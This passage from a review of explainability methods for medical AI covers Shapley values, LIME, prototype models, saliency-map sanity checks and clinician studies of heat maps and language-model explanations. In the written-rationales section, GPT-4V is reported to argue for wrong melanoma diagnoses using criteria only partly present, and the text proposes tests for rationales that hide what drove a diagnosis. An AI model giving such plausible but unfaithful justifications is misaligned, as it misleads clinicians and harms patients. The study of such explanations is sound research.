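where M is the number of inputs, S is any group of inputs that leaves out input i, |S| is the size of the group, and f(S) is the prediction when the model knows only that group. Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, so in practice software usually estimates the answer.

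Lundberg and Lee give a good argument for this rule by showing that it is the only way of dividing a prediction into a sum that has three properties: the shares add up to the prediction, a missing input has a share of zero, and an input's share doesn't fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But the theorem assumes that everyone agrees on what the model would predict with some inputs unknown.

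Lundberg and Lee define a model's prediction from only some of a patient's inputs as its average prediction among patients who share those values. Because this average is hard to compute, they also offer a shortcut that treats the inputs as unrelated and fills in the missing ones with values from patients in general. The two methods can give different results for the same model. For example, a model might ignore age and predict a 50% risk for patients with high lactate and 10% for the rest. If half of the patients are old, and 80% of the old patients have high lactate compared with 20% of the young ones, the model's average prediction is 30% among all patients and 42% among old patients. For a patient known only to be old, the shortcut therefore gives 30%, while the full definition gives 42%.

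For an old patient with high lactate, the shortcut gives lactate all 20 points above the average and age none. The full definition gives lactate 14 points and age 6, because knowing that a patient is old raises her expected risk from 30% to 42% before her lactate is known. A doctor who saw "+6" beside age would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model uses age. The shortcut avoids this mistake, but it requires running the model on combinations of values that may hardly ever occur in real patients.

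### LIME

LIME, described by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, explains a single prediction by testing the model on altered copies of the case. The software makes many copies, for instance by greying out different patches of an image, and records the model's output for each one. It then fits a simple formula, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and presents the formula's weights as the explanation.

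More exactly, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes this sum small, while limiting how many features g may use:

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]²

Here z is an altered copy, f(z) is the real model's output for it, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees, but around ten minutes to explain a large image network.

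The choice of π changes LIME's results, as the lactate example shows. Suppose LIME fits the formula "base + lactate effect + age effect" to the four rows of the table. If all four rows have equal weight, it gives lactate 25 points and age 15, the same as the Shapley values. If the patient with neither factor is so far from our patient that her row gets zero weight, it gives lactate 30 and age 20, with a base of 0%. The model, however, would predict 10% for a patient with neither factor. Other weightings can give numbers in between. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual weights are a rule of thumb, and derive the weights that make its results match the Shapley values.

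Ribeiro and colleagues admit two further limits of LIME. First, no set of image patches can explain a model that responds to the whole image, such as one that calls every sepia photograph "retro". X-rays stored with black and white reversed would cause the same difficulty in a hospital. Second, if the model's behaviour is complicated even for cases close to the current one, a simple formula may not fit it. LIME can estimate how well its formula fits, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this estimate to the user. Clinicians would benefit from seeing it, because a poor fit is a reason to ignore the explanation.

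### Similar cases and prototypes

Software retrieves similar cases by using a network to turn each image into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and finding stored images whose embeddings are close to the current image's. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this method for skin photographs in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. Their system showed the two closest training images from patients in the same skin-tone group and the closest one from the other group.

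All the retrieved images had the same diagnosis as the model's prediction, so if the model mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, the doctor would see three melanomas. If the system had retrieved the nearest images regardless of diagnosis, it might have shown her a mixture of moles and melanomas, which would suggest a borderline case. The retrieved images also don't show whether the network treats them as similar because of the lesion's border, the lighting in the room, or something else.

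A prototype model makes its prediction by comparing a new image with prototypes, which are typical image parts that it learned during training, each linked to a diagnosis. It scores how closely each prototype matches some part of the image and combines the scores into an answer. The mammography network that Grote offers as a compromise is one of these case-based models. Prototypes are more faithful explanations than retrieved cases in one respect, because the prototypes shown are the ones that produced the score. But the similarity scores still come from embeddings, so a radiologist may see that the model matched two patches without seeing what they have in common.

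### Written rationales

Xu and colleagues also tested explanations in prose. Their own network made the diagnosis, and they asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can analyse images, only to explain it, including when the diagnosis was wrong.

A rationale made this way is an argument for a diagnosis that another network has already reached. It can't show how that network reached the diagnosis, because GPT-4V has no access to the network's calculations. If the researchers had swapped their network for one that reached the same diagnosis by detecting a ruler at the edge of the photograph, GPT-4V would have received the same request, with nothing in it to prompt a different rationale.

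In one case from Xu and colleagues, the network had classified a photograph of an atypical but benign mole as a melanoma. GPT-4V supported the wrong diagnosis by applying the standard signs of melanoma to the mole, and wrote that its two halves did not match in shape. The researchers found that the rationales rarely included invented signs but often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. Three dermatologists rated how accurately the explanations described the skin and how much they supported diagnosis. These ratings are useful, but they don't measure whether the explanations were faithful to how the network reached its classification.

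A single language model can also provide both the diagnosis and the reasons. The reasons might reflect what produced the diagnosis, and researchers can test whether they do by changing one detail of a case at a time. For example, they could add a remark that a senior colleague suspects pneumonia. If the model's diagnosis switches to pneumonia and its rationale mentions only the cough and fever, the rationale has left out what changed the diagnosis. They could also delete a finding that the rationale presents as decisive and see whether the diagnosis stays the same. A failure on such a test is more informative than a pass, because a pass covers only the details that the researchers thought to change.

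### Randomised networks

The best-known tests of heat maps also change one thing and watch how the explanation responds. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output one layer at a time. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

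Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed when researchers scrambled the network, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did not, no matter how much of it they scrambled. With two other methods, a person could still make out the bird from the test photograph in their maps after several layers of scrambling, even though the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to the original.

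In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network could only guess the labels of new images, yet its Guided Backpropagation map for a handwritten zero marked most of the digit as evidence. The researchers write that if an explanation stays the same after someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it cannot explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

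They suggest that the methods that failed act partly like edge detectors, which trace outlines in a picture without any training. This is especially dangerous in medicine, because a crisp outline of the ribs and heart will look like a map of relevant anatomy whatever the network has learned.

The result also complicates early evidence for heat maps. In one of Selvaraju and colleagues' studies, Guided Grad-CAM pictures helped untrained people identify the stronger of two networks even when both gave the same answer. But Guided Grad-CAM pictures barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the network's weights. These findings are hard to reconcile, though the pictures may reflect differences between two trained networks even if they don't reflect the scrambling.

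Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) repeated the scrambling test on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. Of eight methods, five failed on images of collapsed lungs and two on images of pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both, but so did Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. The earlier test used different images and a different standard. Arun and colleagues passed a method if scrambling the network changed the map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray would. Whether a method passes therefore also depends on the images and the threshold.

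Whether a method passes the weight-scrambling test also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied one method to several networks that find objects in photographs, and singled out one for which the maps failed the test. More recent designs try to build the map into the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier of this kind, whose maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised its weights. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model really uses, but the test can only rule a method out. It can't establish that a map is faithful, because a picture of random noise generated from the weights would also change completely, without explaining anything about the model.

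### Finding the disease

Researchers have also compared heat maps with areas that radiologists marked by hand. Arun and colleagues scored each map from 0 to 1 on how well it picked out the marked pixels and left out the rest. For comparison, they made a template by averaging the marked areas from earlier images and used it for every patient.

| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
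| Same template for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, did significantly better than the template. For showing a doctor where the disease was, the other seven methods were about as good as, or worse than, using the same picture for every patient. On the pneumonia images, two methods located the disease better when applied to a randomised network than to the trained one. XRAI's maps, however, didn't change enough to pass the scrambling test. Arun and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants software to locate a disease train a network to do that.

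Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods on ten findings in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, a larger comparison published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Two radiologists outlined the findings as the reference, and three others drew their own outlines to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but on average its overlap with the reference was 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its highest-scoring point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often.

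Results varied widely between findings. For lung lesions, the overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists', while for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) it was 56.1% better. Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places, as one would expect from its coarse grid. It did better when the model was more confident, so doctors get worse maps when the model is uncertain, which is probably when they most want help.

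Support devices such as tubes and pacemakers gave the most puzzling result. The model scored 0.969 at detecting them, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, yet the map's highest-scoring point was on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Grad-CAM may have missed the evidence the model used, or the model may have recognised patients with devices from something else in the image, in which case the map could have been correct.

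Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether poor localisation comes from the model or the method. This is the main limit of all such tests as measures of faithfulness. They check whether the map marks the disease, but if a model relies on a hospital's metal token, a faithful map should mark the token and would score very poorly. Good localisation doesn't establish faithfulness either, as the chest tube example showed.

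The main comparison, like the PulmoX-Net review, covered only images that the model had classified correctly. This kept the model's mistakes from counting against the heat map methods, but it left out the cases where the model was wrong.

Later results for Grad-CAM have not been much better. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* tested it on three sets of 3D scans, which consist of many slices. A radiologist who did not know which model had produced each map judged that 37 of 150 Grad-CAM maps highlighted the right slice and that none pointed to the core of the lesion. The paper proposed a rival design and had only one radiologist rate the maps, but zero out of 150 is hard to attribute to biased scoring.

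*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* measures how the model's performance relates to the regions that a saliency map ranks highly, without using radiologists' outlines. The usual method starts with a blurred image and sharpens the highest-ranked regions first. If the map is faithful, the model's answer should recover quickly. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM did worse on one such measure than a random mask. The paper urges caution about that measure. This kind of test is also open to doubt more generally, because a half-blurred X-ray is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may not show how it handles a normal one.

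### When explanations disagree

Arun and colleagues also separately trained two networks of the same design and compared their heat maps for the same X-rays. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps for collapsed lung scored between 0.176 and 0.643, depending on the method. Outlines from networks trained to mark the collapsed lung scored 0.976. Differences between the heat maps don't prove that either map misrepresents its network, because the networks may have learned different cues. But a hospital that retrained its software could find that the heat maps highlighted different areas even when the diagnoses stayed the same.

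Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction from the same model, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, using a model that warns up to eight hours in advance that a hospital patient may deteriorate. For one patient, the model was right, and two explanation methods each listed the three factors that had supposedly contributed most. One method ranked the vital sign that triggered the alarm first, but the other did not list it. For another patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians interviewed for the study were not very worried by this as long as the alerts were accurate.

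An explanation is supposed to show what drove the model's prediction, while the alarm depends on what happened to the patient, so the method that named the vital sign was not necessarily the faithful one. The model might have predicted a dangerous drop in blood pressure from a rising heart rate, in which case the list without blood pressure could have been more faithful.

Some disagreements arise because the methods measure different things. In the lactate example, 25 points is lactate's fair share of the rise above the baseline, and 30 points is how far the prediction would fall if only the lactate were normal. Both figures are correct, but a doctor who sees "lactate: +25" on a screen is rarely told which measure it is. A hospital that changed its explanation software could also change the numbers without changing the model.

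### From auditing a model to treating a patient

Explanations have been most useful to developers. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) used them to investigate models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, and found that the models relied on cues unrelated to the disease. Grote cites their paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Finding such a fault before a hospital buys the software could protect the patients whose X-rays it would have read.

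In an example from outside medicine, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to decide whether a message came from an online discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. It classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. The accuracy figure did not reveal the problem because the test messages had the same headers. In another experiment, people without expertise in machine learning used LIME's explanations to choose words for a model to ignore, which greatly improved it.

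This is strong evidence that explanations can reveal real faults. It also counts against the critics' most sweeping claim, that explanations reveal nothing true about a model, since such explanations would be unlikely to expose the headers. But it doesn't show that a doctor could catch an error this way while treating a patient.

One reason is that a developer can combine many weak clues. If a pneumonia model relies on a hospital's metal token in every image, but the heat map marks the token in only 30% of them, a developer who looks through 200 maps will see it marked about 60 times and will have little doubt that something is wrong. A doctor who looks at one map has a 70% chance of seeing nothing unusual, which may reassure her.

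The developer can then cover the token and run the model again, which a doctor treating a patient usually can't do. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that Saporta's team drew a similar distinction, saying heat maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

If developers use explanations to find and fix a model's obvious faults, the errors that remain in the finished product will tend to be ones the explanations didn't reveal. Doctors who see the same kind of explanation are therefore less likely to catch these errors than the developers' success would suggest.

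A doctor may still be better placed than any developer to catch an error in a patient's data. Suppose someone has entered a patient's lactate as 22 instead of 2.2, and the model predicts a high risk of death. A feature attribution would show that nearly all of the risk came from lactate, and a doctor who had seen the real result an hour earlier would know that the prediction was worthless. She can spot the mistake because the explanation points to an input she can check against what she knows about the patient. The explanation doesn't need to be perfectly faithful for this, as long as it correctly identifies lactate as the main factor.

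## Experiments with heat maps and comparison images

A heat map that marks an irrelevant part of an X-ray protects the patient only if the doctor notices the problem and rejects the model's answer. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians do this, using a vignette study, in which clinicians judge cases described in text or images instead of treating patients.

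### Deliberately biased models

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, with a median age of 34. They reviewed cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure. For each case, they read the symptoms, examination findings and laboratory results, looked at a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

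The first two cases came without AI and set a baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heat maps. According to The Hospitalist, a ninth case came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

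In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the university's writers Malcom and Smith report that one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps marked areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that another model tended to predict heart failure in overweight people, and that its explanations highlighted body fat.

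| | Diagnostic accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Accurate model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

The biased models reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy far more than the heat maps restored it. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed diseases their patients didn't have. In an example from Michigan Engineering, the model had plainly highlighted features outside the lungs on an X-ray of a patient without pneumonia, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

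Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm. They estimate that the maps recovered 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps may therefore have made the harm slightly worse or undone more than half of it. The experiment rules out a full recovery, but it can't show that the maps had no effect.

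It also gives little support to the fear that heat maps make clinicians follow bad advice. With the biased models, the heat map group was slightly more accurate, whereas it should have been less accurate if heat maps mainly persuaded clinicians to accept the model's advice. The small gains with both kinds of model look more like explanation X than explanation Y in the invented example, but they are too uncertain to be strong evidence.

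### Did explanations fail, or did these heat maps?

Sarah Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the maps in this experiment to be obvious, with the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the illness, and had expected participants to notice. The maps also seem to have been faithful, since they highlighted the shortcuts that the researchers had trained into the models. The technical failures of heat maps therefore don't explain the result. Real faults would often produce less obvious maps, so clinicians who missed these deliberate faults would probably miss many of them.

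But to spot the fault from a patch of colour over a bone, clinicians had to think of bone density, connect it with age, and realise that the model was using age as a substitute for disease. Jabbour made a similar point to Malcom and Smith, saying that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. With a feature attribution for the same model reading "age over 80: +40 points", the clinicians could have skipped those steps. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against explanations that name the model's inputs than against heat maps.

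The choice of participants may also have affected the results. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* notes that no radiologists took part. Radiologists have more practice at reading chest X-rays and might have spotted the odd maps more often. However, they don't usually decide on treatment in a hospital, so the researchers tested the people who would receive this kind of advice. Michael Sjoding, one of the senior researchers, hopes that specific training would help clinicians use such models better. That is possible, but this experiment offers no evidence for it.

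Each clinician also saw only three biased cases, which left little chance to learn to recognize a bad map. The result is still a strong reason not to rely on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model when general hospital staff read them. It does not show whether other explanations, or better-prepared readers, would do better.

### Ten sonographers and a prototype model

Prototype models might avoid part of this problem because they show the reader comparison images as well as highlighted areas. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) describes one that estimates gestational age, the length of a pregnancy so far, from ultrasound images of the fetal head. It places the pregnancy in a range of about two weeks. The researchers simplified the model so that four prototypes accounted for 80% of its reasoning on average, but the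 user still didn't see all of it.

Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar, all working in the UK, judged 65 images three times. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and saw the estimate with its prototypes and heat maps in the third. Everyone completed the stages in the same order, at least 24 hours apart.

The participants' average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

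Between the second and third stages, six people improved, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, one of them by 4.6 days. The ten changes that Nicolson and colleagues list give a 95% interval for the average effect from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. When responses vary this much, ten people are too few to tell whether an explanation is useful.

Some of the changes look like persuasion. One participant's estimates fell inside the model's range 49% of the time in the second stage and 98% in the third, and this person's error dropped by 7.1 days. Another participant's rate fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This participant commented that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Because the model was much more accurate than its users, anything that made them agree with it was likely to reduce their errors, whether or not they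 understood it better.

The other participant who improved by 7.1 days agreed with the model only 29% of the time at first and 37% later. This participant wrote that the explanations showed where to look but were sometimes completely off. The explanations may have directed the participant's attention to useful parts of the scan without persuading them to accept the model's answer. Practice could also account for the improvement, since this was the participant's third time through the images.

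### Measuring appropriate reliance

Nicolson and colleagues compare the model's error with the error in the participant's first, unaided estimate. They can't simply count how often people accept right and wrong answers, because an estimate in days is rarely exactly right. The participant should move towards the model's estimate if it is closer to the truth than hers, and otherwise keep her own or move away from the model's.

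Suppose a pregnancy is at 30 weeks, a sonographer guesses 26, and the model estimates 29. Revising her guess to 27 counts as appropriate reliance, although she is still three weeks off. Staying at 26 counts as under-reliance. If she had first guessed 30 and moved to 31 because the model estimated 33, that would be over-reliance.

Reliance was appropriate by this measure for 65.8% of images with the estimate alone and 69.2% with the explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the third stage, people ignored a model that was better than they were about twice as often as they relied on it too much.

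The measure is better than a simple count of agreement because it depends on whether the advice was worth following, but it can still give a high score to blind trust. A sonographer who moved towards the model's estimate on every image, without looking at the scan, would get a score equal to the share of images on which the model was closer. That share was probably high, given such a large gap in accuracy. The overall score is therefore informative only alongside the separate rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. It also does not distinguish a tiny move towards the model's estimate from adopting that estimate completely.

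A second measure, the weight of advice, records how far people move:

weight of advice = (first guess − revised guess) / (first guess − model's estimate)

A sonographer who changes an estimate from 20 weeks to 23 after the model estimates 24 has a weight of 0.75. The average weight was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, again too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

Confidence rose slightly when the explanations appeared, from 3.33 to 3.39 out of 5. Ratings of trust in the algorithm fell from 3.30 to 3.00, but this change was not significant. The ersatz understanding argument predicts this rise in confidence without a clear gain in judgement, but people may also grow more confident by repeating a task. Participants' average comfort with the idea of using such tools in their own practice fell from 4.30 at the start of the study to 3.50 at the end.

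People who rated the explanations as more helpful tended to improve more, with a correlation of −0.74 between helpfulness ratings and the change in error. None of the characteristics the researchers recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have used them to choose which staff should see the explanations.

The task was also unusual for sonographers, who normally measure structures such as the head's circumference and look up the fetus's age on a growth chart. They don't train to judge age by eye, so they may have relied on the model more than they would in familiar work. The explanations were unfamiliar and had little to do with how they usually reason.

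### Dermatologists and explained melanoma diagnoses

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to explain diagnoses in clinicians' own terms. Their model looks for features that dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The model therefore bases its diagnosis on the features it lists, but nobody can interpret how its neural network detects them.

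The explanation named each feature the model had found and outlined where Grad-CAM located it. The researchers used outlines because the dermatologists they consulted found that a coloured heat map hid the lesion.

The 116 participants were almost all dermatologists, 82 of them board-certified. Most diagnosed the same 15 images, one of which was a repeat, in three phases at least two weeks apart: first without AI, then with the model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. About half the lesions were melanomas and the rest were ordinary moles. The model diagnosed about 81% of the test images correctly.

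Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on melanomas and on moles, rose from 66.2% without AI to 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis. It was 73.2% with the explanation added, not a significant further gain. With the explanations, confidence rose by an average of 12% and trust in the model's decisions by 18%, and both increases were significant.

The dermatologists agreed with 63% of the model's errors when they saw only the diagnosis and 67.9% when they also saw the explanation. This 4.8-point rise has an interval from −1.2 to 10.9, so it may be due to chance. Agreement over all images rose from 77.1% to 79.5%, a statistically significant increase.

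If the model was right on 81% of images, these figures imply that the dermatologists' agreement with its correct diagnoses rose from about 80% to about 82%. In signal-detection terms, they became a little more inclined to accept the model's advice (c went from about −0.59 to −0.69) and no better at telling good advice from bad (d′ went from about 0.52 to 0.46), as the persuasion account predicts. The evidence is weak because the crucial increase, in agreement with the model's errors, was not statistically significant.

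Two other findings fit the same account. When the dermatologist and the model both diagnosed melanoma, trust was higher if the model's reasons resembled those the dermatologist had given in the first phase. The correlation was modest, at 0.23, but it suggests that dermatologists trusted explanations partly because they seemed plausible. The interface also showed whether the model had strong or weak evidence, but average trust was almost the same for confident predictions (6.95 out of 10) and uncertain ones (6.96). Warning doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, as Ghassemi proposes, may therefore require something more noticeable than a change of wording in the explanation.

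### Practice and explanation

The fixed order makes all of these changes hard to interpret. By the time the dermatologists saw an explanation, they had already looked at the same lesions twice and had seen the model's diagnosis of each. Greater confidence could come from the explanation or from familiarity. In the first phase, they had also labeled lesions using the same list of features that the explanations later used, which gave them practice in reading those explanations. If half of the participants had seen the explained version before the plain one, the researchers could have separated the two effects.

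*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), a second study by some of the same researchers, did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, half of them melanomas, first with AI that gave no explanations and then with AI that did. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

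The researchers suggest several reasons why the result differed from the earlier one. The newer model was more accurate, at 86.5% on its internal test set, and showed only its highest-confidence explanation, whereas the earlier model could show several. Participants also only had to make a diagnosis, without rating their trust and confidence each time. These reasons are all plausible, but the order was fixed here too, so practice could account for some or all of the 2.8-point gain.

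Chanda and colleagues defend the repeated images in the eye-tracking study by citing research in which physicians had only a limited ability to recognise scans they had seen before. This addresses the concern that participants remembered individual lesions, but they could still have become better at the task overall or more used to the software.

The study also tracked where the dermatologists looked, using webcams for some and a dedicated device for others. They paused on more points when they disagreed with the model than when they agreed, both with explanations (22.7 against 16.7) and without them (19.6 against 14.2). This is some evidence that they didn't accept the model's diagnoses automatically. It is less clear that explanations improved their scrutiny, because explanations also put more on the screen to look at.

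In a brain imaging study that Din and colleagues rate among the stronger ones in their review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans first without AI, then with an AI prediction, and finally with both a prediction and a heat map. The heat maps were made with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps from many slightly altered copies of an image. Accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map added, but only the first increase was significant. The order should, if anything, have favoured the heat map, since the neurosurgeons had the most practice by then.

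A randomised comparison in the same review avoids the problem of order, but it measured different outcomes in different people. Researchers assigned 118 non-experts to see counterfactual images, LIME explanations or maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network. The counterfactual group reported the best understanding, most trust and greatest satisfaction. These ratings can't show whether a clinician would reject more of the model's errors.

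### Local and global explanations

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) asked whether the type of explanation matters. They had 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists, read chest X-rays with AI advice. Local explanations pointed to a specific area of the current X-ray. Global explanations gave more general reasoning and showed similar images from earlier examinations, according to Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*. "Global" here covers more than an account of the model's behaviour across all patients, because the comparison images accompany a particular case.

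AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global* reports that when the AI was right, physicians were correct in 92.8% of cases with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the AI was wrong, they were correct in only 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Physicians with local explanations were thus 7.5 percentage points more accurate when the advice was right and 2.5 points less accurate when it was wrong. On these figures, a hospital would get more correct diagnoses from local explanations than from global ones as long as the AI was right more than a quarter of the time.

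The table shows the results of the same calculation used for the dermatologists. For the X-rays, the calculation counts every wrong diagnosis after wrong advice as acceptance of that advice. This overstates acceptance if physicians sometimes rejected the AI's answer but chose another wrong one.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues (2024), diagnosis only | 80% | 63% | 0.52 | −0.59 |
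| Chanda and colleagues (2024), with explanation | 82% | 68% | 0.46 | −0.69 |
| Prinster and colleagues, global explanation | 85% | 74% | 0.41 | −0.84 |
| Prinster and colleagues, local explanation | 93% | 76% | 0.74 | −1.09 |

Physicians who saw local explanations were better at telling right advice from wrong, but they were also more inclined to accept advice in general. Neither account alone predicts this pattern. A highlighted area may have made a correct finding easier to confirm, since the physician could look straight at it, but it may have done little to expose an incorrect one. That would help patients whose X-rays the AI read correctly but would not protect the others.

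The study compared two kinds of explanation with each other, so it can't show whether either is better than none. For example, global explanations might have distracted physicians from good advice while local ones had no effect. The physicians' low accuracy when the advice was wrong is also hard to attribute to the AI without knowing how they would have done alone, because the X-rays the AI got wrong may have been difficult.

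Physicians also spent less time considering the advice when the explanation was local. Paul Yi, a senior researcher on the study, said in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* that radiologists and other physicians tended to trust the AI more quickly with local explanations, whether or not its advice was accurate. This saves time when the advice is good, but accepting bad advice faster would be consistent with automation bias. Prinster and colleagues conclude that the type of explanation affected performance and trust even when physicians were unaware of it, so asking physicians which type they prefer may not reveal which is safer.

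Prinster's results also bear on whether the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment made mistakes because they lacked expertise. Radiologists made up 60% of Prinster's participants, yet when the advice was wrong, the group as a whole still got about three-quarters of the cases wrong. The two experiments used different cases and different errors, so the comparison is only a hint, but it gives little reason to expect that skill at reading X-rays would solve the problem.

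### Few cases and no patients

Most of these experiments gave each clinician only a few AI-assisted cases, with six in Jabbour's and about 15 in each of the melanoma studies. A doctor who uses the same software every day might learn that its map is usually wrong for small nodules, or might stop looking at the map after a hundred correct answers. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured only immediate reactions.

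No patient was present either. Jabbour's clinicians could at least check the model's prediction against symptoms and laboratory results, whereas the dermatologists had to judge images without the patient's history. In a clinic, they could have asked whether a mole had changed or compared it with others on the same person. Such information might help a doctor reject wrong advice, with or without an explanation. Without it, people probably depend more on the AI.

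The researchers also controlled how often the AI was wrong, either directly or through the cases they selected. In Jabbour's experiment, half of the AI-assisted cases used a biased model. If the reported averages are accurate, AI would lower overall accuracy when biased models were used in more than about 20% of cases without heat maps, or about 33% with them. The gap between these thresholds is uncertain because the differences between the two groups were small. A hospital would also need to know how often its own model fails in this way, which it may discover only after clinicians have followed the model's errors.

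The melanoma studies also controlled the mix of diseases. Half of their test lesions were melanomas, compared with about 22% in the source collections, which contained only lesions that doctors had thought suspicious enough to biopsy. In ordinary practice, most lesions are clearly benign, so a model that wrongly labelled even a small share of moles as melanomas could produce more false alarms than correct warnings. Convincing explanations for those false alarms could lead to many unnecessary operations.

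## Experiments with written explanations from language models

The melanoma explanations that Chanda and colleagues tested could only name skin features from a fixed list. A language model can write an argument for almost any diagnosis, which gives readers more reasoning to check but also more that could persuade them. The results of two experiments published in 2026 seem to conflict on which effect is larger. In one, radiologists diagnosed more patients correctly when a language model explained its reasoning. In the other, written reasons caused lay people to make more errors when the AI was wrong, and primary care physicians seemed to benefit less from explained predictions than from unexplained ones.

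### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 US radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patient cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

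The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. A control group worked without AI, and the other three saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4, which had the same descriptions and images. Each of these three groups saw responses to a different prompt. A plain request for a diagnosis produced a short answer of 63 words on average. A request to explain the diagnosis step by step produced 189 words, and a request for several possible diagnoses produced a ranked list of five, with a brief reason for each, in 209 words. The researchers left all the model's errors in the advice.

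The short answer was little more than a diagnosis, but it could include a sentence or two of reasons, which mostly repeated the case description. The experiment therefore compared a lot of explanation with very little, rather than with none.

| Advice | Radiologists | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
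| Ranked list | 30 | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

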